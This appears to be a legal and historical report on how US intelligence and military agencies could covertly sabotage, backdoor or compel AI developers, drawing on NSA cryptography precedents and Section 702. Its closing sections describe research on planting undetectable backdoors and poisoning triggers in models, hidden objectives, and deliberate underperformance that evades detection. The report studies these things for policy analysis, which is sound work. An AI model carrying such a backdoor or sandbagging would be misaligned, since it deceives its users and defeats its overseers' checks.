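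In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to let the committees, rather than the president, decide when to limit notice. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and in 2010 Congress settled for the 180-day rule and a requirement that the president give written reasons for limiting notice.

Snider's argument works best for operations that last for years. A long campaign to hold back a foreign AI programme would need repeated funding, and a sensible president would want others to share the political blame if it went wrong. But telling eight people is a weak check on an operation such as corrupting a single training run, which could be cheap enough to fund from the reserve and finished well within 180 days. The eight would also have to judge technical claims, for example that the damage could not spread to other users' systems, without asking an expert on their own staff.

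### When the armed forces do it instead

Title 10 of the U.S. Code governs the armed forces, and Title 50 governs most intelligence work. The two overlap because soldiers can take part in covert action and the CIA can help in a war. The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, for example, was a covert action carried out under military commanders.

The covert action law exempts traditional military activities, under three conditions that the negotiators set in 1991. Military personnel must act under a military commander, the activity must relate to fighting that is under way or that American leaders have approved or begun to plan for, and the United States must intend to acknowledge its part in the overall operation. A secret step can therefore qualify if it prepares for an open war. Recruiting foreigners to help would normally fall outside the exception for routine support and so require a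 finding.

The House Intelligence Committee complained in 2009 and again in 2016 that the Pentagon stretches this boundary. According to DeVine, the committee said in 2009 that defence officials described secret intelligence work as preparation for military operations if it had "the slightest nexus" to an operation that might one day take place. Such work could then avoid oversight by the intelligence committees, while the defence committees lacked jurisdiction to examine it as intelligence.

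In 2018, however, Congress made the exception much wider for cyber operations. The U.S. Code section *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* treats a clandestine military operation in cyberspace as a traditional military activity, even when there is no fighting and the government intends to hide both the operation and its own role. The president or the secretary of defense must authorise the operation, and it must serve one of several purposes. It may form part of a military plan made in anticipation of hostilities "or as directed by the President or the Secretary", defend against attacks on American government or military systems, or support information operations.

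The legislators who agreed on this text said that doubts about the earlier law had limited the Pentagon to proposing cyber operations it could carry out openly. They saw no reason to allow secret operations on land, at sea and in the air but not in cyberspace. The change lets commanders act faster and with agreement from fewer people outside the Pentagon.

| | Covert action under Title 50 | Clandestine military cyber operation under Title 10 |
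|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The president, through a finding | The president or the secretary of defense |
| Who in Congress hears of it | The intelligence committees, or eight leaders | The armed services and appropriations committees |
| When they hear | Before it starts, with exceptions | Within 48 hours afterwards if it is "sensitive", otherwise in a quarterly briefing |
| Statutory ban on influencing American politics and media | Yes | None in the 2018 provision |

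The U.S. Code's *Notification Requirements for Sensitive Military Cyber Operations* requires the 48-hour notice. An operation is sensitive if it is meant to have a cyber effect on a terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not openly fighting, and if it carries at least a medium risk of outcomes such as retaliation, unintended detection or collateral damage. The secretary of defense may also decide that an operation without such a risk warrants notice.

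### The CIA sabotages a foreign state's AI project

Suppose the CIA recruits an engineer at a foreign government's AI laboratory and has him introduce small errors into a training run, so that the finished model performs badly and nobody knows why. This sabotage meets the definition of covert action because it is meant to weaken another state's military or economic position and the CIA wants to hide its role. None of the exceptions applies, so the president must approve a finding before the CIA spends any money on the operation. He must also tell the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight before it starts, unless he withholds advance notice from both and later explains why.

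It is less clear when the operation becomes covert action. The CIA may have recruited the engineer years earlier to report on the laboratory, and that would not have required a finding. If officers later ask him which errors would be hardest to detect, they may be gathering intelligence or planning sabotage. They would be wise to get a finding at that point, but section 3093 doesn't specify exactly when one is required.

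The president may also have signed a broad finding years ago, for example one that authorises efforts to hold back the same country's weapons programmes. His lawyers could argue that this finding covers sabotage of the AI laboratory. Congress would still have to receive notice of a "significant undertaking" under the old finding, but the president would not have to determine that sabotaging AI was necessary.

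If a private firm did the hacking for the CIA, the finding might have to disclose that an outside party was involved, depending on whether the firm counted as a contractor. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May 2026, would limit intelligence agencies' support for offensive cyber operations by organisations outside government.

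### The military does the same by cyber operation

If military hackers instead introduced the same errors through the laboratory's network, the 2018 provision would determine whether the operation was a covert action. If the operation meets the provision's conditions, it is a traditional military activity rather than a covert action, so it needs no finding. The secretary of defense can approve it without the president's signature, though a president may well insist on deciding something this dangerous himself. If the operation is sensitive, as sabotaging a major power's AI laboratory surely would be, the secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours afterwards. The intelligence committees have no right to notice under these provisions, although some of their members also sit on the defence committees.

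Whether the operation meets the conditions is harder to judge. If the laboratory had built tools that were attacking Pentagon networks, the military could say it was defending those networks. If the laboratory was simply ahead in AI research, the military would have to rely on a war plan or on the phrase "as directed by the President or the Secretary". Read on its own, that phrase could cover almost anything the secretary ordered, but the wording also allows a narrower reading, in which the order must be part of a military operation plan. The provision also describes the secretary's cyber powers as a means of defending the United States and its allies, but a secretary who regarded a rival's AGI as a threat could say that sabotage was defence.

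The notice rule also has a gap, because it covers effects on a country, including its armed forces and proxies. A private developer such as DeepSeek does not clearly count as a country, so the Pentagon could argue that an attack on the company required no notice within 48 hours. It would still have to include the operation in its next quarterly briefing. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) argues that the notice rule would not change oversight of certain cyber operations that prepare for a conventional attack. The military might plant hidden code in an AI data centre during peacetime, for use if war broke out, and would then make the most important decision long before any damage occurred.

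The CIA and the military could therefore cause the same damage under very different rules. An official who wanted to avoid telling Congress in advance would have a clear reason to give the job to the military. The CIA would still be the better choice for an operation that depended on a recruited engineer, because the 2018 provision covers only cyber operations and "associated preparatory actions", and it is unclear whether recruiting an insider counts as preparation.

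### An American model altered for foreign governments

If an intelligence agency persuades an American developer to alter the model it sells to foreign governments, the legal result depends on what the alteration does. If it secretly sends the agency everything that foreign officials type, its primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, much like the rigged cipher machines that the Swiss firm Crypto AG once sold, so no presidential finding is necessary. The agency might still have to tell the intelligence committees, because its rules treat a markedly new way of collecting intelligence as a significant activity. The agency decides whether a method meets that test and then generally has 14 days to report it, according to DeVine. By custom, it may brief only the two most senior members of each committee on especially sensitive collection.

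If the alteration instead makes the model give a foreign finance ministry bad advice, or perform slightly worse when a foreign army's engineers use it to design missiles, the aim is to influence conditions abroad. The president then needs a finding and must report it in the usual way. The developer's part would be significant, so the finding should disclose it unless the developer counts as a contractor. Section 3093 doesn't require anyone to tell the developer's board, its other customers or the foreign governments, and it doesn't let the president force the developer to help.

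If an alteration makes a model both collect intelligence and give bad advice, its primary purpose is again in question. An agency could claim that the alteration was mainly for collecting intelligence and that the bad advice was incidental. Members of Congress would find it hard to test that claim without knowing how the model behaved and how the agency used it.

Americans who use the same model may also receive distorted answers, including on political subjects. The law bans covert action "intended" to influence American politics and opinion, so the agency could argue that it meant to mislead only foreigners and that the effect at home was an accident. The wording supports this argument, although it would be weaker if the agency's staff had predicted the effect and gone ahead. The developer could reduce the risk by giving foreign governments a separate version, but might still break federal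 fraud laws, which a finding cannot override.

### An agency secretly slows an American developer

Suppose, finally, that officials think an American developer is moving dangerously fast, and an agency secretly corrupts its experiments or spreads rumours to frighten its investors. Section 3093 defines covert action to include only activities meant to influence conditions abroad. The agency wants to change what happens inside an American company, so this is not a covert action, and the rules on findings don't apply.

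The agency cannot treat that as permission. It would need some other legal authority, and the limits on domestic intelligence work would be an obstacle. Damaging the company's computers could also be a crime. The director of national intelligence now also leads the government's dealings with AI companies. A bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May 2026 would bar the director from having police powers or internal security functions.

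Government lawyers might try to bring the operation under section 3093 by pointing to a foreign aim. For example, the president might have privately agreed with a rival state that both countries will slow down, and want to keep his side of the bargain without admitting it. The purpose would then arguably be to influence military conditions abroad. But rumours meant to turn the American public against the developer would break the ban on influencing public opinion. Quiet technical sabotage might not, because "policies" in that ban most naturally means government policies, not a company's release schedule. Whatever the method, a finding could not authorise crimes against the company, violations of its constitutional rights or breaches of any other federal statute.

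A real FBI investigation into suspected theft of model weights would be a more plausible route. It could delay the company by months and would not require a presidential finding. Officials who opened the investigation mainly to cause that delay would be abusing their investigative powers, but section 3093 contains no test for telling a pretext from a genuine case.

Section 3093 would require the president to tell Congress about any of this only if it was a covert action. But DeVine explains that a more general rule in Title 50 requires him to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, including illegal ones. The officials responsible would therefore have to report their own offence or risk someone else reporting it. The developer would have no right to notice under section 3093, and might know only that its experiments kept failing.

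## How the NSA tried to control civilian cryptography

Until the 1970s, the NSA had cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, largely to itself in the United States. University researchers and companies then began to design strong codes. Over the following decades, the agency tried to restrict their publications, weaken their products and shape the standards that businesses followed. This is the fullest precedent for an intelligence agency responding to a powerful technology developed outside government.

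The NSA reads foreign governments' messages and also protects American ones, so good civilian codes could both hurt and help it. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the agency feared that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, notice weaknesses in the codes they already had, or learn something about American codes, some of which the NSA expected to use until 2030. But businesses were starting to send money and records between computers, and without good codes they would be exposed to fraud and foreign sabotage.

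### The warning letter of 1977

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. They developed it without access to secret material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes in Stanford's magazine.

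In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference where Hellman's group would present more. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but reporters from Science magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA.

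Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which subjects he should avoid, but its staff refused to tell him. He then asked Stanford's lawyer, who thought publishing was legal but advised Hellman to present his two students' papers himself, because a long court case would harm a young researcher more. That October, Hellman presented the papers while the students stood on the stage, and the government took no action.

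Many researchers assumed that the NSA was behind the letter. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that Meyer had written it on his own initiative, and the NSA's new director, Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research. The committee added that the rules on cryptography were so vague that uncertainty about them discouraged scholarly work. A letter from one employee could therefore discourage researchers whether or not his superiors knew about it.

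### How a secrecy order works

The NSA's next method had a clear legal basis in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Act lets the government forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application, even if the inventor has never taken public money. The rules appear in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*.

The patent office screens every application against lists of sensitive technologies that defence agencies supply, and shows those agencies any application whose disclosure might harm national security. If the head of an agency believes disclosure would be harmful, the office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, quotes an official who described his office's role at this stage as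 "basically ministerial". The order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times. An inventor may appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. In 1980, anyone who broke an order risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

Few patent applications result in secrecy orders. In the 1979 fiscal year the Patent and Trademark Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them on applications that already carried classification markings.

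In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering an encryption device. The order included no explanation, duration or instructions for appealing. Another order stopped four inventors from selling a voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios. The scrambler cost about $100, according to Time, and the NSA had been impressed enough to offer the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, but they declined both.

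A second internal history, from 1996, records that NSA staff disagreed about the scrambler. The agency's engineers and the officials who protected American communications opposed an order because similar technology was already public, but the codebreaking side wanted one. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security", according to a passage that a reader posted below Schneier's (2021) *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*.

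Publicity led the government to rescind both orders before any court ruled on them, Davida's in June 1978 and the Seattle group's on 11 October. Reason's *Data Privacy* reported that the NSA now considered the danger "less severe than originally perceived".

The government still uses the act regularly. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The government imposed 356 new ones that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, but only two of them at the NSA's request. The Federation's *Invention Secrecy* explains that some orders only prohibit export, while the strictest forbid all disclosure and require secure storage. Orders on purely private inventions might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew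 of no one who had challenged them in court on that ground.

The Invention Secrecy Act would give an agency little control over an AI project. It applies to patent applications, and a developer can keep its training methods as trade secrets and train or sell a model without a patent. A secrecy order could matter more to a company with a new chip design, since chipmakers rely more on patents.

### Information that is secret from its creation

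Information about nuclear weapons is subject to a much stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, among other things, according to the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982). Such information is "born classified", meaning that even an idea a private scientist has while working alone is secret from the start, without any official review. A patent applicant, by contrast, is usually free to discuss an invention until the government issues a secrecy order.

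The government tested the rule in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author had used public sources, but a court issued a preliminary injunction against publication. The injunction was lifted after a newspaper printed similar information, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts. No higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional when applied to a private citizen's own work.

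Inman wanted a comparable law for cryptography. An NSA panel had given him three choices: do nothing, seek new legislation, or ask researchers and companies to cooperate voluntarily. He tried legislation first, but the proposal was "dead on arrival", according to the history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

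Another problem with a born-secret rule for AI is that the mathematics used to train a frontier model is also used in translation software and medical scanners, whereas few people have an innocent reason to work out how to build a hydrogen bomb. Congress would have to define the forbidden knowledge narrowly enough to exempt those uses, and clearly enough that an engineer would recognise it immediately in her own notes.

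### Inman's voluntary review and the power of grants

After the bill failed, Inman asked for voluntary cooperation. In 1979 he publicly warned of "a very real and critical danger" from unrestrained discussion of cryptology, as quoted on a slide from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. The American Council on Education then set up a nine-member study group, which included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had not sought security clearances and could not judge for themselves how much secrecy was necessary.

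Instead, the group proposed that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but could still ignore the outcome. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, argued that basic research was hard to separate from practical knowledge and that a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one.

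The review was mild in practice. By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The National Research Council found no lasting damage to research and described the arrangement as still in effect in 1996. Corrigan-Gibbs, relying on Inman's recollection, says it stopped working after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. Perhaps the procedure formally remained in effect after most authors had stopped using it.

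Voluntary review suited cryptography because the field was small. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had the experts to read them. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might reach a journal before anyone could object. AI research is far too large for such a scheme, although frontier developers already keep much of their best work from competitors.

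The NSA also tried to influence which research received money. From 1977 the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of basic research, sent the NSA cryptography proposals for comment but refused to accept unexplained objections. The NSA approved a proposal from Ronald Rivest of MIT, who later used the money to help develop RSA, a widely used encryption method. According to the agency's history, the proposal was worded so generally that NSA reviewers "did not spot the threat".

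In 1980 the NSA offered to fund proposals by Rivest and his colleague Leonard Adleman in place of the National Science Foundation. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified, so he took the foundation's money, on condition that he report any results that might need classifying and delay publishing them for up to 60 days. MIT negotiated less strict terms for Rivest. Research funding would give an agency less influence over a frontier AI developer, because private investors pay for most of the developer's research.

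### A shorter key for the Data Encryption Standard

The NSA could influence thousands of products at once through a national standard. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards wanted a single method for protecting unclassified government data and asked the NSA to help evaluate candidates. The bureau chose IBM's design and issued it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other businesses adopted widely.

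The main controversy was over the length of the key, the secret string of ones and zeros used to encrypt and decrypt a message. Anyone can attack a cipher by trying every key, and each extra bit doubles the work. DES used a 56-bit key, which has 2<sup>56</sup> possible values, about 72 quadrillion, while an earlier IBM design had used 128 bits. A 48-bit key has 1/256 as many possible values as a 56-bit key, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many.

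Critics accused the NSA of shortening the key and of planting a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only it could exploit. Inman said in 1979 that the allegation of tampering was "totally false". The Senate committee had already reported that the agency "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. According to the NSA's history, the agency asked IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides compromised on 56. Corrigan-Gibbs therefore calls Inman's denials misleading, if not incorrect.

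Critics wrongly inferred that the NSA had put a trapdoor in DES. Some of the changes that the agency suggested strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that few people outside the NSA knew about. The critics had reason to be suspicious, though, because the NSA had asked IBM not to discuss some of what its tests had shown, and outsiders could not tell whether this secrecy concealed an improvement or sabotage.

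Inman later described the aim as a code that would protect people and companies against anyone "other than a country with a dedicated effort" to break it. A country other than the United States might make that effort, and the advantage such countries had over everyone else would shrink as computers became cheaper. A scientist at a government workshop in 1976 estimated that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key within a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

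By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used the standard. It then announced that it would stop endorsing them after 1988 and promote classified hardware instead, which alarmed the banks. Partly in response, Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave responsibility for unclassified standards to the bureau, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA remained influential because NIST still depended on its expertise.

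### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES. Officials feared that a mass market for such phones would make wiretaps useless, and in April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip as an alternative.

The Clipper chip used a cipher called Skipjack, which the NSA had designed and kept classified. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip transmitted the key for that conversation, encrypted with its permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves of the permanent key, combine them and listen. Supporters argued that the chip would protect callers from criminals and foreign spies, since Skipjack's 80-bit keys were much stronger than those of DES.

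Almost everyone who sent NIST written comments opposed the plan. NIST adopted it anyway in February 1994 as a voluntary standard, and AT&T put Clipper in its telephone. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could defeat the mechanism that gave police access and still use Skipjack.

The flaw was embarrassing, but weak demand was a larger problem for Clipper. Its main feature helped the police rather than the person buying the telephone. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a device that let American officials listen, and free encryption software without escrow was already circulating. In 1995 the government included 750,000 related encryption cards in a large defence order, but it could not create private demand. By 1996 Clipper had failed commercially, and officials were offering easier export to companies that built another form of access into their products.

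### Export controls and the Bernstein case

Export controls were compulsory, so they gave the government more power over companies. The State Department treated most encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, and the NSA advised it on licences. Software companies that did not want to maintain two versions of a product had a reason to sell the weaker, exportable version at home as well. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) described the NSA and the FBI arguing openly for limits on exports while Microsoft and others pressed to sell their best products abroad.

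The rules also covered technical information, including program code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech under the First Amendment, and later that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one.

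The victory was incomplete. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before they could decide it. In 2003 a judge dismissed what remained of the case. In a separate case in 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the controls.

Bernstein's argument would help an AI researcher who wanted to publish training code or a paper. It is less certain to help a company that wanted to publish model weights, because no one can read billions of numbers as an explanation, and a court might treat them more as a machine than as speech.

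The NSA came to support looser controls in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). Inman eventually changed his mind too. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted strong codes more slowly than he had feared, and that he would now be more interested in getting good encryption to businesses quickly. Diffie joined the Cryptologic Hall of Honor in 2020. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the Center for Cryptologic History, marked the event.

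### Dual_EC_DRBG: a generator with a possible hidden key

As open controls weakened, the NSA could still influence the design of products. Encryption depends on unpredictable numbers, because an attacker who can predict a key does not need to break the code. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating such numbers. NSA staff had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was unusually slow.

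The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians can multiply a point on such a curve by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number, s. At each step it calculates sQ and releases most of it as output, then calculates sP to get its next secret number.

Suppose that whoever chose the points started with a private number d and set P equal to dQ. That person can take the output sQ and multiply it by d:

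d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The result reveals the generator's next secret number, and therefore all its later output. The generator withholds 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly test all 65,536 possibilities. To anyone without d, the numbers look close to random.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They observed that the standard did not explain where the points came from, but they did not accuse NIST or the NSA of keeping d. NIST left the method in place.

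In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme to make commercial encryption easier to defeat, partly by influencing standards. The Times said that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness that Microsoft researchers had found in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST quickly advised people to stop using the generator. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In April 2014 NIST announced that it was removing the generator from its standard.

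The mathematics proves that a hidden key could exist, and the leaks are strong evidence that the NSA wanted one. But the agency has never published such a key, and nobody outside the NSA has produced a message that the agency decrypted with one. The claim that the NSA held the key is therefore a very well supported inference rather than an established fact.

Others can also exploit such a weakness. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The following year, Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed that intruders had replaced the point Q in Juniper's version of the generator in 2012. Whoever knew the matching secret number could then have decrypted customers' traffic. An agency that persuaded an AI developer to build in a hidden trigger would run the same risk, because a thief who copied the weights might find the trigger or replace it.

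### Crypto AG: a supplier that the agencies owned

Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold cipher machines to governments that did not trust American or Soviet equipment. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company through intermediaries. The NSA helped design its machines so that the agencies could read many customers' messages. The company sold to more than 120 countries over several decades. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

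The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the ownership in February 2020, using an internal CIA history and German records. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later that year found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that the company belonged to foreign services. The evidence is much better than for Dual_EC_DRBG, although the full CIA history remains unpublished.

Most employees did not know about the arrangement. Some engineers noticed that the ciphers were weaker than they needed to be, but managers discouraged them from fixing the problem. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who knew nothing about the arrangement, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. The operation survived the publicity that followed. An intelligence agency that secretly controlled an AI company might similarly need only a few people who understood why certain changes were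 necessary.

A weakened product is not always evidence of an intelligence operation. In the 1980s Philips bought the maker of a pocket device for sending encrypted text and replaced its DES encryption with a weaker method. A Dutch journalist argued that the NSA had ordered the change, but the reader who posted below Schneier's article thought that export rules might explain it. Without a document from Philips or the NSA, both explanations are guesses.

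### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI resembles cryptography in that civilians developed it, both armies and ordinary businesses want it, and a few suppliers serve many users. Altering one popular model could affect as many people as altering a national standard. But the civilian lead is larger in AI. The NSA understood attacks on DES before academics discovered them, and Britain's GCHQ secretly invented a form of public-key encryption before Diffie and Hellman published theirs. Today, agencies buy their most capable models from AI companies.

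Governments can restrict AI openly more easily than they could restrict cryptography. The mathematics of RSA fits on a sheet of paper, and some 7,000 people wrote to MIT for a copy, so nobody could confiscate it. Training a frontier model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which officials can count, license or disconnect. They lose this advantage once a developer or a thief publishes the model's weights, because copies then spread much as encryption software did in the 1990s.

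Intelligence agencies also have closer relations with AI developers than the NSA had with the inventors of civilian cryptography. Inman had to fly to California to find out why academics cared about encryption, and the scrambler's inventors turned down the NSA's contracts. Frontier AI developers already take Pentagon contracts and work with the NSA on models before release. An agency that wants to influence these companies can ask them, and a company that depends on government business may find it harder to refuse. Outsiders would see no warning letter or secrecy order.

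The most worrying parallel with AI is covert alteration. Shumow and Ferguson found the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG by reading a published formula. A backdoor in an AI model would be harder to find, because inspecting the model's weights does not reveal what each one does, and testers can put millions of questions to the model without happening on the one phrase that changes its behaviour. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of machine learning model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. Their proof does not cover today's large language models in general, but it rules out any guarantee that enough testing will always find a backdoor.

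Planting a hidden trigger in an AI model may take only a small number of doctored documents. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model was far smaller than a frontier model, so the result does not show that subtle sabotage would be as easy.

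Experiments on detection have had mixed results. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described training a model with a hidden objective and challenging four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute described a harder test, in which one team trained models to underperform deliberately and another tried but failed to identify them reliably.

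Microsoft researchers reported better progress in February 2026 with a scanner that searches a model for traces of the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner requires access to the weights, and it works best when the trigger always produces much the same response. A backdoor that made a model give one foreign ministry slightly worse advice would be harder to detect. If the ministry used the model through the developer's website, it could ask questions but could not examine the weights, like the fourth team in Anthropic's experiment.

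## Secret orders to companies in the United States, Britain and China

The United States, Britain and China all have laws that allow intelligence agencies to order an unwilling company to help them and forbid it to tell anyone. The best-known American one is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which agencies use to obtain foreigners' communications from American companies. Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but the agencies may keep using it until March 2027.

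### How Section 702 works

Suppose the NSA wants to read the email of an engineer at a Chinese state AI laboratory who uses an American email service. Under the traditional FISA procedure, the government would have to show a judge probable cause that she was an agent of a foreign power. The judge would sit on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. Section 702 lets the government target foreigners abroad without asking the court about each one.

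Instead, the attorney general and the DNI send the court a certification once a year. It describes the kinds of intelligence the agencies want and the rules they will follow when they choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they have collected. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the DNI's office lists four subjects the court has approved: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. The court examines the rules and the agencies' record of following them, and can demand changes or approve the certification for up to a year.

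The government may then send a company a directive ordering it to help with the collection and keep that help secret. The government pays the company for its work, and the law protects the company from customers' lawsuits, a protection that the telegraph companies in SHAMROCK wanted but never got.

To target the engineer, an NSA analyst must record the reasons for believing that she is a foreigner abroad and that her account is likely to yield intelligence covered by a certification. The NSA gives the company the engineer's email address, and the company supplies her messages. Justice Department lawyers review the analyst's decision later, but no judge approves her as a target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, 20% more than the year before. They had 606 under the parts of FISA that require individual court orders based on probable cause.

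Besides email providers, the government can compel telephone companies to help it obtain calls, and internet providers to give it access to the "backbone", the main lines that carry internet traffic, as Grayer (2026) explained in *FISA* for CNN. An oversight board revealed in 2023 that the government had gained approval in 2022 for another "highly sensitive technique", but the board did not describe it.

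### Searching the collected messages

Messages from anyone who writes to the engineer, including American researchers, may end up in the agencies' databases. The agencies may not use Section 702 to target Americans, or to target a foreigner in order to reach a particular person in the United States. But they may search what they have already collected for the name of an American or a company, so an FBI agent could look for messages that mention OpenAI. The agent would not need a warrant, but would normally need approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer, and the search would have to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

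The FBI reported 7,413 searches for US persons' information in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary on the community news site anoni.net, gives the 2022 figure as 119,383.

Congress has been divided for years over whether these searches should require a warrant. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government does not need one to read information it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can consult a suspect's tax returns without one. It adds that the FISA Court has declined four times to treat such a search as a separate Fourth Amendment event. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January 2026 that a warrant rule would be a mistake in matters as serious as terrorism and espionage, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Critics reply that the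 government could collect the information without a warrant only because it promised to target foreigners, so it should get one before searching that information for an American. A federal judge in Brooklyn largely accepted this argument in a ruling unsealed in January 2025 and held that the FBI had needed a warrant for the searches in that case.

The tax comparison is weaker than it looks. A taxpayer knows what is in a tax return and who has it, but an American AI developer cannot know which of its foreign partners the NSA is watching. The FBI could learn what the developer's staff had told those partners about a new model, even if it did not suspect the developer of anything.

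### Yahoo's challenge and the PRISM documents

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702. When the government sent Yahoo directives under the act that year, the company refused to comply and argued that the surveillance violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The government asked the FISA Court to compel it. Yahoo's lawyers had to argue without seeing some of the government's evidence and procedures, which were shown only to the judge.

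The act expired in February 2008, before the judge had decided the case, but he held that the directives remained binding and in April ordered Yahoo to obey. Yahoo appealed but could not get the order suspended during the appeal. The government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo began to hand over data. That August the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISA Court, ruled against the company. It agreed that Yahoo could defend its customers' rights, but held that the government needed no warrant for foreign intelligence surveillance of people believed to be abroad, and that the safeguards were good enough to make the surveillance reasonable.

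In January 2009 the Court of Review published a censored opinion that left out Yahoo's name. Lawyers at other companies could see that a company had fought a directive and lost, but Yahoo still could not tell its users that it was the one.

In June 2013 The Guardian and The Washington Post published NSA slides leaked by Edward Snowden. The slides described PRISM, the NSA's name for collecting messages from internet companies under Section 702, and listed nine participating companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and Yahoo. According to one slide, the NSA collected data "directly from the servers" of these companies, but the companies denied giving it such access. In a 2014 report, the oversight board largely supported the companies. It explained that the government sent each company specific addresses and the company returned the matching messages, so the NSA could not browse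 the servers freely.

Until the government released about 1,500 pages from the Yahoo case in September 2014, anyone who read the slides would have had trouble telling a company that had gone to court from one that had volunteered. Outsiders would have the same trouble today with an AI developer that received a directive.

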